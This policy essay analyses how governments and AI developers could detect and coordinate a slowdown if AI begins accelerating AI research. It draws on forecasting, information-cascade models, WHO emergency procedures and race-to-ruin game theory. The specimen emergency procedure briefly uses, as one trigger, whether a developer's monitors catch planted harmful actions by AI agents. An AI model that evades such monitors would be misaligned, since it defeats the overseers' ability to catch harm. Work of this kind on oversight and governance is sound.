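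Forecasters can be too optimistic about AI's abilities and still underestimate AI acceleration. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, described a very rapid takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. But METR's assessment surprised the project. If METR is right, the speed-up AI is giving Anthropic's research is five months ahead of the scenario.

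AI seems unusually hard to forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some areas where the stakes are very high. A slowdown may be harder to forecast than AI's abilities because it depends on politics. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted the technology well have a much worse record on politics and culture.

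If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress, a trigger based on their forecasts will go off late. Almost all the progress that the panel expected by December had arrived by May. That gap is close to the longest delay that joint pacing could survive in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Thin trading, insiders and vague questions

Prediction markets grew into a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, but their prices can still be badly wrong. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of a forecasting company that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large prediction market. Nobody could make that much unless many prices were wrong. Alexander also complains that markets cover only a small range of popular questions. They rarely offer conditional questions, partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly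 because sports betting attracts more customers.

A developer could afford to manipulate a thinly traded contract. If other traders were offering to sell 100,000 contracts at prices spread evenly between 50 and 70 cents, the developer could push the price to 70 cents by buying them all. That would cost $60,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. In a busier market, better-informed traders would sell until the price came back down. A market on catastrophe would also understate the risk if traders bid too little because they doubted that anyone would be around to pay out.

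AI developers' staff have the best evidence, so a prediction market's price would be most accurate if they traded. But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will stay away, which reduces trading, and staff who could influence the result would have a financial reason to do so. A monitor could instead collect confidential forecasts from employees at every developer and publish only the median.

AI forecasters could provide estimates for questions that attract few traders. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. But AI forecasters usually run on models from the leading developers, so they may share the same errors. A developer's own model might also be forecasting whether that developer should slow down.

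A question's wording can make even an accurate forecast misleading. METR defined a tripling of progress in terms of "effective compute", the computing power an earlier team would have needed to match a later model. For example, doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute fourfold. Progress would have tripled if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

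A precise rule can also exclude events that people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

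### A contract that could trigger a slowdown

The most promising contract would pay out based on a measurement of something that has already happened. Suppose a monitor takes 11 weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, to estimate how fast each developer progressed between January and March. From April until the estimate comes out in June, traders could bet on whether the fastest developer's pace was at least 2.5 times its 2024–25 pace. If the market price triggered a slowdown during those months, the slowdown couldn't change the January–March pace, so it wouldn't make the price wrong.

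Developers could agree to delay their next large training runs until June if the average price over two weeks is above 70 cents. Averaging the price, and ignoring it unless enough money is at stake, would make manipulation more expensive. The rules should bar developers and the monitor's staff from trading, and should specify the tests, the baseline and what happens if the monitor gets no access. If the market tends to underestimate AI progress, developers should choose a lower threshold, perhaps 50 cents. They would then delay unnecessarily more often, but each delay would last only until June.

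## Keeping governments from copying one another's response

A government can look at how other governments have responded to AI acceleration, as well as at forecasts and monitors' verdicts. If eight governments have restricted AI development, a ninth may reasonably suspect that they know something it doesn't. But if most of the eight were following the first two, their restrictions are much weaker evidence than they seem. Economists call this an information cascade, a series of decisions in which each party copies earlier ones and ignores its own evidence.

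### How two decisions can settle the rest

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants. At first, everyone thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on the 51% and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

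*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such herds choose wrongly. We can apply its model to governments that decide one after another whether to restrict AI. Suppose AI acceleration is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and each government has its own evidence, which is right two times in three. Each government sees what earlier ones decided but not their evidence.

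- The first government follows its own evidence.
- The second can infer the first one's evidence from its decision. If its own evidence agrees, it does the same. If not, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.
- If the first two both restricted AI, the third does too, even if its own evidence is reassuring. Two restrictions have a probability of 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 if the danger is real and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 if it isn't, which makes the odds of danger 5 to 2. The third government's reassuring evidence halves the odds to 5 to 4, so danger is still 56% likely.
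- The fourth knows that the third would have restricted AI anyway. It therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and copies it, as do all later governments.

If the first two make different choices, their decisions cancel out and the third government is in the same position as the first was.

After two decisions, there is a 5/9 chance of a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of a wrong one, and a 2/9 chance that the process starts again. About 29% of cascades (two in seven) are therefore wrong, however many governments join. Governments can also cascade into inaction, with later governments doing nothing because the first two did nothing. If nine governments instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 14% of the time.

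A cascade also misleads anyone who judges the danger by counting governments. If nine governments had each found danger independently, the odds of danger would be 512 to 1, but if the last seven had copied the first two, the odds would still be 5 to 2, the same as after the first two.

### Why a little public evidence can break a cascade

Because a cascade contains so little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can end it. Suppose all nine governments have restricted AI and a public report then finds that acceleration is harmless. Even if the report is right only 56% of the time, a tenth government with reassuring evidence of its own will not copy the others. The same would be true if 90 governments had restricted AI instead of nine.

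Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how often cascades are correct when 1,000 people decide in turn, each with private evidence that is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of cascades are correct. If public evidence as accurate as one person's private evidence is released an average of once over the whole sequence, this rises to 86%. With an average of ten releases, it rises to 98%.

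But they show that noisy public information can leave some people worse off if it is released before anyone has decided, because early decisions then reveal less about the private evidence behind them. This drawback disappears once a cascade has started, because decisions made during a cascade reveal no private evidence anyway.

One objection is that governments can do more than restrict AI or leave it alone. Banerjee points out that herds disappear if people can vary their choices finely enough to reveal exactly what they know. A slightly worried government could, for instance, ask for slightly more testing. But Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds can still form if people can also choose when to act. Many government decisions are also fairly coarse. A ban on a model reveals little about whether officials thought it 55% or 95% likely to be dangerous.

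### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Groups of six students had to work out which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two light marbles and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light, so a single draw matched the right urn's majority color two-thirds of the time. Each student saw one draw privately, heard the earlier predictions and then made their own, earning $2 if it was correct.

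In 56 rounds of the main version, the early predictions should have outweighed a contrary private draw. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%), and in some of them students settled on the wrong urn. The 15 rounds without cascades are encouraging, because a student who refuses to copy gives later students new evidence.

People who make the same choice may still be using their own information. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices. Likewise, an outsider who sees only that governments' policies match can't tell whether officials relied on their own evidence.

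Incentives can make copying worse. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions with different rewards. When they rewarded people for agreeing with the group, they saw substantial cascades. Officials may face a similar incentive if they expect more blame for being wrong alone than for being wrong with everyone else.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

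Governments can also choose when to act, and a government that waits can learn from the others' decisions. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) finds that potential investors may each hold back to see what the others do, and that investment can stop altogether even when their combined information would justify it.

A small example with two governments, A and B, shows how. As before, each has evidence that is right two times in three. A government that acts gains 1 if the danger is real and loses 1.5 if it isn't, and waiting one round reduces any gain or loss by 10%. If A has alarming evidence, acting immediately is worth 2/3 − 1/3 × 1.5, or about 0.17. But if A knew that B would immediately follow its own evidence, waiting would be worth 0.25, because A could avoid acting if B found no danger.

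B would like to wait for the same reason. In equilibrium, an alarmed government acts at once with probability two-thirds, which makes acting and waiting equally attractive, and a government with reassuring evidence never goes first. When both are alarmed, their combined evidence makes the danger 80% likely, but there is a one in nine chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as a sign that it probably found nothing, and neither ever acts.

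Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed party will often go first, because it has the least to learn by waiting. This can make a cascade start even sooner. If the first government's evidence is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right 67% of the time, the second government should follow the first whatever its own evidence shows. Every later government should do the same, so the whole group will be wrong 30% of the time.

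### How countries copied pandemic measures

The best evidence that governments copy one another in an emergency comes from COVID-19. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced measures against the disease in spring 2020, and concluded that governments followed one another's lead. They add in *Follow my leader* that neighbours' decisions seem to have influenced the timing more than epidemiological factors did. Countries with stronger democratic structures reacted more slowly but were more sensitive to what other countries did.

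This is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove a cascade. A government might have closed its schools because it thought its neighbours knew more, or because their closures made its own easier to defend politically. All governments also received some of the same warnings, including the World Health Organization's March description of the outbreak as a pandemic. And a government that copied its neighbours could still have been right to act before it had good data of its own, because infections were rising quickly.

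Copied measures can do lasting harm. Wennberg said that by May 2020 more than 100 countries had introduced laws that negatively affected democratic processes (Linköping University, 2020). A government that restricts AI in a hurry should set a date for reviewing the decision, so that a measure introduced on weak evidence doesn't become permanent by default.

### National responses to AI warnings

The main AI powers have responded too differently to form one worldwide herd. In 2025, the United States published an action plan to speed up AI development and remove regulations. In 2026, it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models and obtained voluntary commitments from companies in the White House accord. The European Union has a binding law whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. China regulates AI services at home and proposed a world organisation for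 AI cooperation in July 2025.

Some of their decisions do look alike, but each has another plausible explanation:

| Similar decisions | Why it might be copying | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The US and UK both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025 | They are close allies, and some 60 countries signed | The US objected to heavy regulation, while the UK said the text did too little on national security |
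| The UK and then the US removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes | The US did so four months after the UK | A new US administration had different priorities |
| The US and China published AI action plans three days apart in July 2025 | China's came second | China released its plan at a major annual conference, and the contents differ greatly |
| EU law and the UK's 2026 proposals both call for developers to report incidents | The EU law came first | Incident reporting is common in other dangerous industries |

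None of these is a documented case of copying. Sebhatu and colleagues could test for copying by comparing the timing of many countries' decisions with local conditions, but that kind of test isn't possible with a handful of AI decisions by four very different governments.

Britain's latest decision seems to rest mostly on its own evidence and on what developers told it. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to secure during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

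- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also had a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls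 for global action* (2026).

Britain's next step depends on other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This resembles the waiting in Chamley and Gale's model, but Britain doesn't seem to be waiting for evidence of danger, since Burnham already warns that the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point. More likely, it is waiting because British rules would achieve little unless the leading AI countries adopted similar ones. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

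That is a coordination problem, in which matching other governments' policies can be useful in itself. The cascade model leaves this out, because each party's gain depends only on whether its own choice was right. Banerjee considers what happens when an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. If this effect is strong enough, everyone chooses the same option. So governments that need to act together have even more reason to make sure the first decision rests on good evidence.

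Governments can also make the same mistake without copying one another if they rely on the same sources. The calculation in which nine governments were wrong only 14% of the time assumed that their errors were independent. If five of the nine relied on a single report that was right two times in three, those five would always form a majority, and the group would be wrong a third of the time. This is a risk with AI because a few developers hold most of the best evidence. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. That would help governments that can't test models themselves, but those that accepted the institute's conclusions would all be relying on one assessment.

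### Sealed assessments with a joint release

Governments can most directly prevent a cascade by reaching their conclusions before they see anyone else's. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if the first few people choose without observing one another and everyone else then sees their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that patients may do well not to tell a second doctor what the first one recommended.

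Each participating government could submit a written assessment to a neutral office by a fixed date, and the office would publish them all at the same time. If each government's evidence is right two-thirds of the time, a majority of three independent assessments is wrong 26% of the time, a majority of five 21% and a majority of seven 17%. So even a small group would do slightly better than a long cascade.

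The assessments should give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that AI has doubled the pace of progress at the leading developer. A label such as "concerned" or "not concerned" would leave out most of what a government knew. The governments should also answer the same questions, with the same definitions and baselines, or nobody will be able to combine their answers.

Sealing also removes the reason to wait. In the example with A and B, both alarmed governments would have to submit their findings by the deadline, and both would learn that the danger was 80% likely. A government could still hold back its real view or negotiate privately with its allies beforehand. Asking each to submit supporting evidence as well would make this harder.

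The drawback is delay, since a fast-moving danger could arrive before the governments had finished if the deadline were three months away. They would therefore need a shorter procedure for emergencies, perhaps with 72 hours for a first assessment. A government that had to act sooner could do so, as long as it published its reasons.

### Publishing the evidence along with the decision

When governments can't decide simultaneously, they can reduce copying by publishing the evidence behind their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier decisions with people who also see the private evidence behind them. In the second case, each person's evidence is available to everyone who decides later, even if that person went along with the crowd, so enough contrary evidence will change later decisions. If nine governments decided in turn and each published its evidence,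 the ninth would be wrong about 14% of the time instead of 29%.

Britain did some of this in November, when the government published the AI Security Institute's letter on the day of Burnham's announcement. The institute also released a *Technical primer*, which explains how AI is speeding up AI research and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. The primer acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Other governments can therefore examine these documents rather than relying only on the fact that Britain is worried.

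Some evidence will have to stay secret because it comes from intelligence agencies or includes developers' commercial information. A government could still publish how confident it is, which kinds of evidence it used and whether another government's decision influenced it. It could also state what it would have concluded from its own evidence alone. Other governments would then know how much weight to give its decision.

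### Scientific panels that don't become a single source

A joint panel can examine evidence that no single government has, and smaller countries can use its findings instead of copying a powerful neighbour. Two such bodies already exist. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, has an advisory panel with representatives nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

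But panel members can copy one another too. If the most famous expert speaks first, the others may keep their doubts to themselves, and governments will receive a unanimous report that rests on one person's judgement. Each member should write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues' results suggest that the least informed should speak first and the best informed last, because people are less likely to set aside their own evidence when the earlier speakers know less than they do. The report should show the full range of estimates as well as the average.

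Two or three panels that worked separately and compared their findings only at the end would be safer still. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest keeping groups apart so that people who decide later can draw on several cascades instead of one. The panels should also use different evidence wherever possible, because their agreement would add little if they relied on the same company's figures. For example, one panel could test models itself while another examined developers' internal records.

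## Writing a procedure for declaring an emergency

Joint assessments show governments how worried the experts are, but leave each government and developer to decide how to respond. When Burnham warned on 30 November that AI was approaching a tipping point, no developer had to change anything. Unlike a warning, a formal declaration comes from one recognised body, relies on a test published beforehand, and imposes known duties from a known date. Each developer then knows both what its rivals have been told and what they are supposed to do.

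The best-known model is the public health emergency of international concern, which the World Health Organization (WHO) first declared in 2009.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), begins with the country where an outbreak occurs. Its officials answer four questions:

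- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. For smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human flu, a single case is enough. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government concerned then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government refuses help assessing the outbreak and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

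The test for an emergency is stricter. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General first consults the affected country. If the two can't agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, including at least one nominated by the affected country. That country can argue its case before the committee but can't ask for a postponement. The committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the decision and must send every country the committee's views.

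A declaration obliges countries to do little. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding and expire after three months unless WHO extends them. The binding duties mainly require countries to explain their own measures. For example, a country that goes beyond WHO's advice and turns away travellers or goods must tell WHO within 48 hours, give its reasons and review the measure within three months.

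### Hard cases

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea confirmed the outbreak. By then, almost 1,000 people had died. Internal documents that reporters later obtained show that officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about antagonising the affected countries. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

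In January 2020, a divided committee delayed WHO's declaration of an emergency over the new coronavirus. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly evenly, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only alternative was nothing, and the committee suggested creating an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, after a second meeting. In that week, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to almost 8,000.

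Tedros declared mpox an emergency on 23 July 2022, two days after committee members split nine to six against a declaration. He could do this because the committee only advises. He also disclosed the numbers, so everyone could see that he had gone against the majority.

The amended regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 and added a higher tier, the pandemic emergency. A disease qualifies if it meets these conditions:

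- It has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies.

The 2020 committee had asked for a level below the existing one, but countries created one above it. The regulations attach almost no separate duties to the new level, so the main difference is that it sounds more alarming. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text applied to 182 of the 196 countries. The United States had rejected the amendments in July 2025.

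### Ebola in 2026

WHO declared no new emergencies in 2025, and that September it ended an emergency over a newer strain of mpox. On 17 May 2026, it declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with Tedros that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

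He had acted on very little confirmed evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in the Congo and two in Uganda, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO withdrew another reported case the same day, after a second test came back negative. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. WHO treated its uncertainty about the number of infections as a reason to act. A monitor of AI acceleration could do the same when its few measurements are alarming and it knows that many others are missing.

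The advice that followed depended on each country's risk. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) told the two affected countries to trace contacts and screen departing travellers. It told their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and other countries mainly to inform travellers and watch for cases. It also asked all countries to report every three months on what they had done.

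The early declaration was clearly justified, but it did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, with the emergency still in force. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports over 12,000 cases a week later. Uganda, under the same declaration, had gone six weeks without a new case by late August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had far fewer cases to begin with. In the Congo, armed conflict kept health workers from reaching patients, and a prompt declaration achieves little where nobody can carry out the measures.

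### Speed or certainty

Volcanologists use graded alerts, which let them give a mild warning before they are sure. New Zealand's levels run from 0 to 5, with 1 and 2 for unrest and 3 to 5 for eruptions of increasing size. In November 2019, scientists raised the alert level for Whakaari, a volcanic island, to 2. That level did not close the island, and tour operators kept bringing visitors. An eruption on 9 December killed 22 people.

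Japan's volcanic alert levels come with instructions, from keeping away from the crater at level 2 to evacuating at level 5. Small earthquakes increased at Mount Ontake about two weeks before it erupted in September 2014, but it was still at level 1 when the eruption left 63 people dead or missing. Attaching duties to each level fixes the problem at Whakaari, but people may then take a low level as permission to carry on.

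The committee that dates American recessions, part of the private National Bureau of Economic Research, goes to the other extreme and waits until the evidence leaves little doubt. It announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. It was faster in 2020, announcing in June that a recession had begun in February, but it later decided that this recession had ended in April, before the announcement.

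That delay is no problem for historians, but it would make a backward-looking committee useless for triggering a slowdown. At their current rate of growth, AI time horizons would become about ten times as long during a 12-month wait. The committee could still date past periods of acceleration each year, so that everyone could see how often the faster procedure had raised false alarms or missed real accelerations.

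### Proposals and laws for AI

The idea of a declared pause in AI development is not new. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps in 2023:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and stops publishing related research.
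3. The other developers find out, either directly, from a public announcement or through an auditor that works with all of them. They pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could be based on public pressure, an agreement between developers, contracts with a single auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett see competition law as a major obstacle, and suggest that notifying developers through a third party might help.

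They left open what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people with very different ideas of what is "sufficiently" dangerous could agree to that. The scheme also fits AI acceleration poorly because a single dangerous model triggers it, and a company could double its pace with thousands of research agents that each pass every test.

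In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect less from voluntary restraint. They argue that rapid international progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, and that governments should prepare for one now. Negotiators could draft treaties in advance, with a fixed core and adaptable parts. American officials, for example, had a draft ready on phasing out certain refrigerant gases years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want agreed red lines that activate emergency protocols, private channels between governments, and formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes. National emergency powers would have trigger conditions set in advance and remain subject to democratic control.

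These preparations would be useful, but waiting for a crisis before acting on AI acceleration is risky. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable and harms all the major powers equally. Acceleration may produce no single shocking event, and the country whose companies are ahead may see it as good news. A declaration based on measurements could come before any visible harm, and the treaties drafted in advance could specify what countries must then do.

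Existing AI laws contain parts of such a procedure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. A scientific panel can alert the EU's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses an EU-wide risk. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that refuse. A California law signed in September 2025 gave developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. It also required the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

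But under these laws, an incident is generally something that has gone wrong, such as a death or a loss of control. A steady doubling of the pace of research would not count. Neither law sets up a joint slowdown.

### A specimen procedure

Suppose the leading developers and their governments sign the following rules in advance. They also set up a small office with a director and with evaluators inside each developer.

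1. A developer notifies the office within 72 hours if its pace on common capability tests reaches 1.5 times its 2024–25 average, or if an AI system completes a month-long research project without human direction. Evaluators and employees can notify the office too. The office immediately tells all signatories that a notification has arrived, but not what it contains.
2. An emergency exists if three conditions hold. The chance that some developer is progressing at least twice as fast as in 2024–25 is 70% or more. That developer's monitors catch fewer than 95% of the harmful actions that evaluators plant in tests. And at least one rival could reach the same point within six months, so that one developer stopping alone would achieve little.
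3. Nine experts without financial ties to any developer, drawn by lot from a standing list, write down their estimates separately before they meet. Developers can present evidence but can't delay the meeting. The committee advises, the director decides, and the office publishes both the votes and the reasons.
4. The director announces the verdict 14 days after the notification. In an urgent case the director can declare an emergency at once, but the declaration lapses after 14 days unless a majority of the committee supports it. If a developer withholds data that a condition depends on, the office treats that condition as met.
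5. Within 48 hours of a declaration, every signatory stops any training run above an agreed size that began after the notification. It also freezes the computing power that its AI agents use for AI research. Products already on sale stay available. Governments block deliveries of new chips to any signatory that refuses inspection.
6. The emergency ends after 90 days unless the committee repeats the test and the director renews it. After a year, only a new agreement between the governments can extend it.

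These numbers are illustrative, and the signatories would have to choose their own. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how they would work. The estimate of 1.9 is above 1.5, so Anthropic would have had to notify the office. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is roughly 40%, so the first condition would have failed and there would have been no emergency. With a proportionally equal interval, the estimate would have had to reach about 2.1 to meet that condition.

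A 14-day deadline is short enough for the current pace of AI, since time horizons would grow by only about 9% while the committee worked. Acting this quickly means accepting some false alarms. Even if the committee's probabilities are accurate, up to 30% of declarations could be wrong about the doubling, and each mistake could delay the developers by three months.

### Where it could fail

Developers may not report honestly. Countries have sometimes been reluctant to report outbreaks because they expect other countries to close their borders to them. The freeze in this procedure applies to every developer, which makes developers less afraid to report, but it also preserves their current ranking. A leader might be glad to notify the office when a rival was catching up, while a developer that was behind might hide its progress or refuse to sign. The evaluators would have to check every notification,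 including alarming ones.

Developers could also rush to start large training runs before a freeze. The rule covers only runs that began after the notification, so a developer that saw its figures approaching 1.5 could start its largest run a week before notifying anyone. To prevent this, signatories could register large runs in advance and let the office stop any run that a developer had brought forward.

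A slowdown might fail if a single capable developer stayed outside the agreement. If that developer could reach the signatories' level within six months, a freeze would give it the lead. Signatories would probably insist on a right to resume if an outsider overtook them, and each would then have to guess how readily the others would use that right. WHO has less of a problem when some countries reject its amendments, because the others can still control outbreaks at home.

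It is hard to decide how an emergency should end. If the freeze expires automatically, developers may restart after 90 days with nothing fixed. Alaga and Schuett's rule, under which developers resume only when they have reached safety thresholds, avoids this but could keep them waiting indefinitely, and few would agree to that. Renewals can also become routine. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force eleven years later. One compromise would be to let the freeze expire on time but limit new training runs to the size of earlier ones until the developer's monitors passed their test.

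Finally, automatic consequences could make the director afraid to use the procedure. WHO officials hesitated over Ebola in 2014 even though their recommendations would not have been binding. A director whose signature would halt billions of dollars' worth of work has much more reason to wait for one more measurement. A lower tier would make it easier to act in doubtful cases. For example, a 40% chance of a doubling could trigger extra inspections and weekly reports without stopping any training. METR's October figures would have been right at that threshold.

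## Showing that others have really slowed down

Every developer can learn from a declaration, on the same day, that it is time to stop, but not whether the others have stopped. Each developer's willingness to stop therefore depends on how soon it would find out what the others did.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how the speed of such news affects a race. Their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* showed that hidden capabilities could break a slowdown in a model where developers could change pace at any moment. In *Racing to Ruin*, each developer runs at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart because rebuilding teams and infrastructure might take too long.

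### When everyone sees a stop at once

There are two developers. A developer that has stopped still earns from its existing technology, but loses some business to a rival that continues. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced developer and disappears once both have stopped. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good.

At each moment, a developer compares the rate at which further progress raises its profits with the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. When two developers are level, racing looks most profitable to one that believes its rival will stay where it is from now on. Fudenberg and Koh show that even with this belief, the race can't go beyond the point where the hazard catches up with profit growth. A developer left racing alone at that point would stop, and its rival knows this. So either can stop there, sure that the other will see it and follow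 at once.

The race also has a minimum length, because the last developer still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises profits at a rate of 80% a year when two rivals are level. Better technology accounts for 30 points of this, and customers taken from the rival for the other 50. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows continuously at 40% a year. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 years, while two rivals may go on for up to 3.5. Doubling the initial hazard lowers the upper limit to 1.7 years. Perfect visibility therefore ends the race, though it doesn't make rivals as cautious as a single company would be.

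### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose each developer learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether its rival is still running or has already stopped. Whoever stops first loses business during the delay and remains exposed to the danger.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples starts when acceleration is already very dangerous, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, or a 63% chance of disaster within 12 months. Progress raises a developer's own profits at 50% a year and cuts its rival's at 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each developer, and racing forever is worth 1.2. If the rival will stop as soon as it hears the news, their formula gives these values for stopping first:

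| Average lag | Value of stopping first, in years of current profits |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 1 month | 9.1 |

If the lag averages more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Two developers who expect each other to race will then both race until disaster strikes, although each would rather have stopped. Stopping together on a known date would still be stable, but neither would stop first. The limit is as long as 15 years only because the example assumes great danger and very patient developers. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30%, it falls to about 2.3 years.

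Once detection is fast enough, the developers always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. With a one-month lag in detection, stopping second instead of first gains a developer about half a year's profits. Each month that both keep racing costs each of them slightly more than that, so neither can gain by waiting for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race then runs past the limit that would apply under perfect visibility, by an expected amount of the same order as the lag. If inspectors cut the lag from ten weeks to one, the overshoot should shrink roughly in proportion.

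### When a rival might never stop

Developers may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer is either rational, and would stop if the other did, or "crazy", and would never stop. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational. A real developer could act like the crazy type because it is convinced its own AI is safe, or because its government has ordered it to continue.

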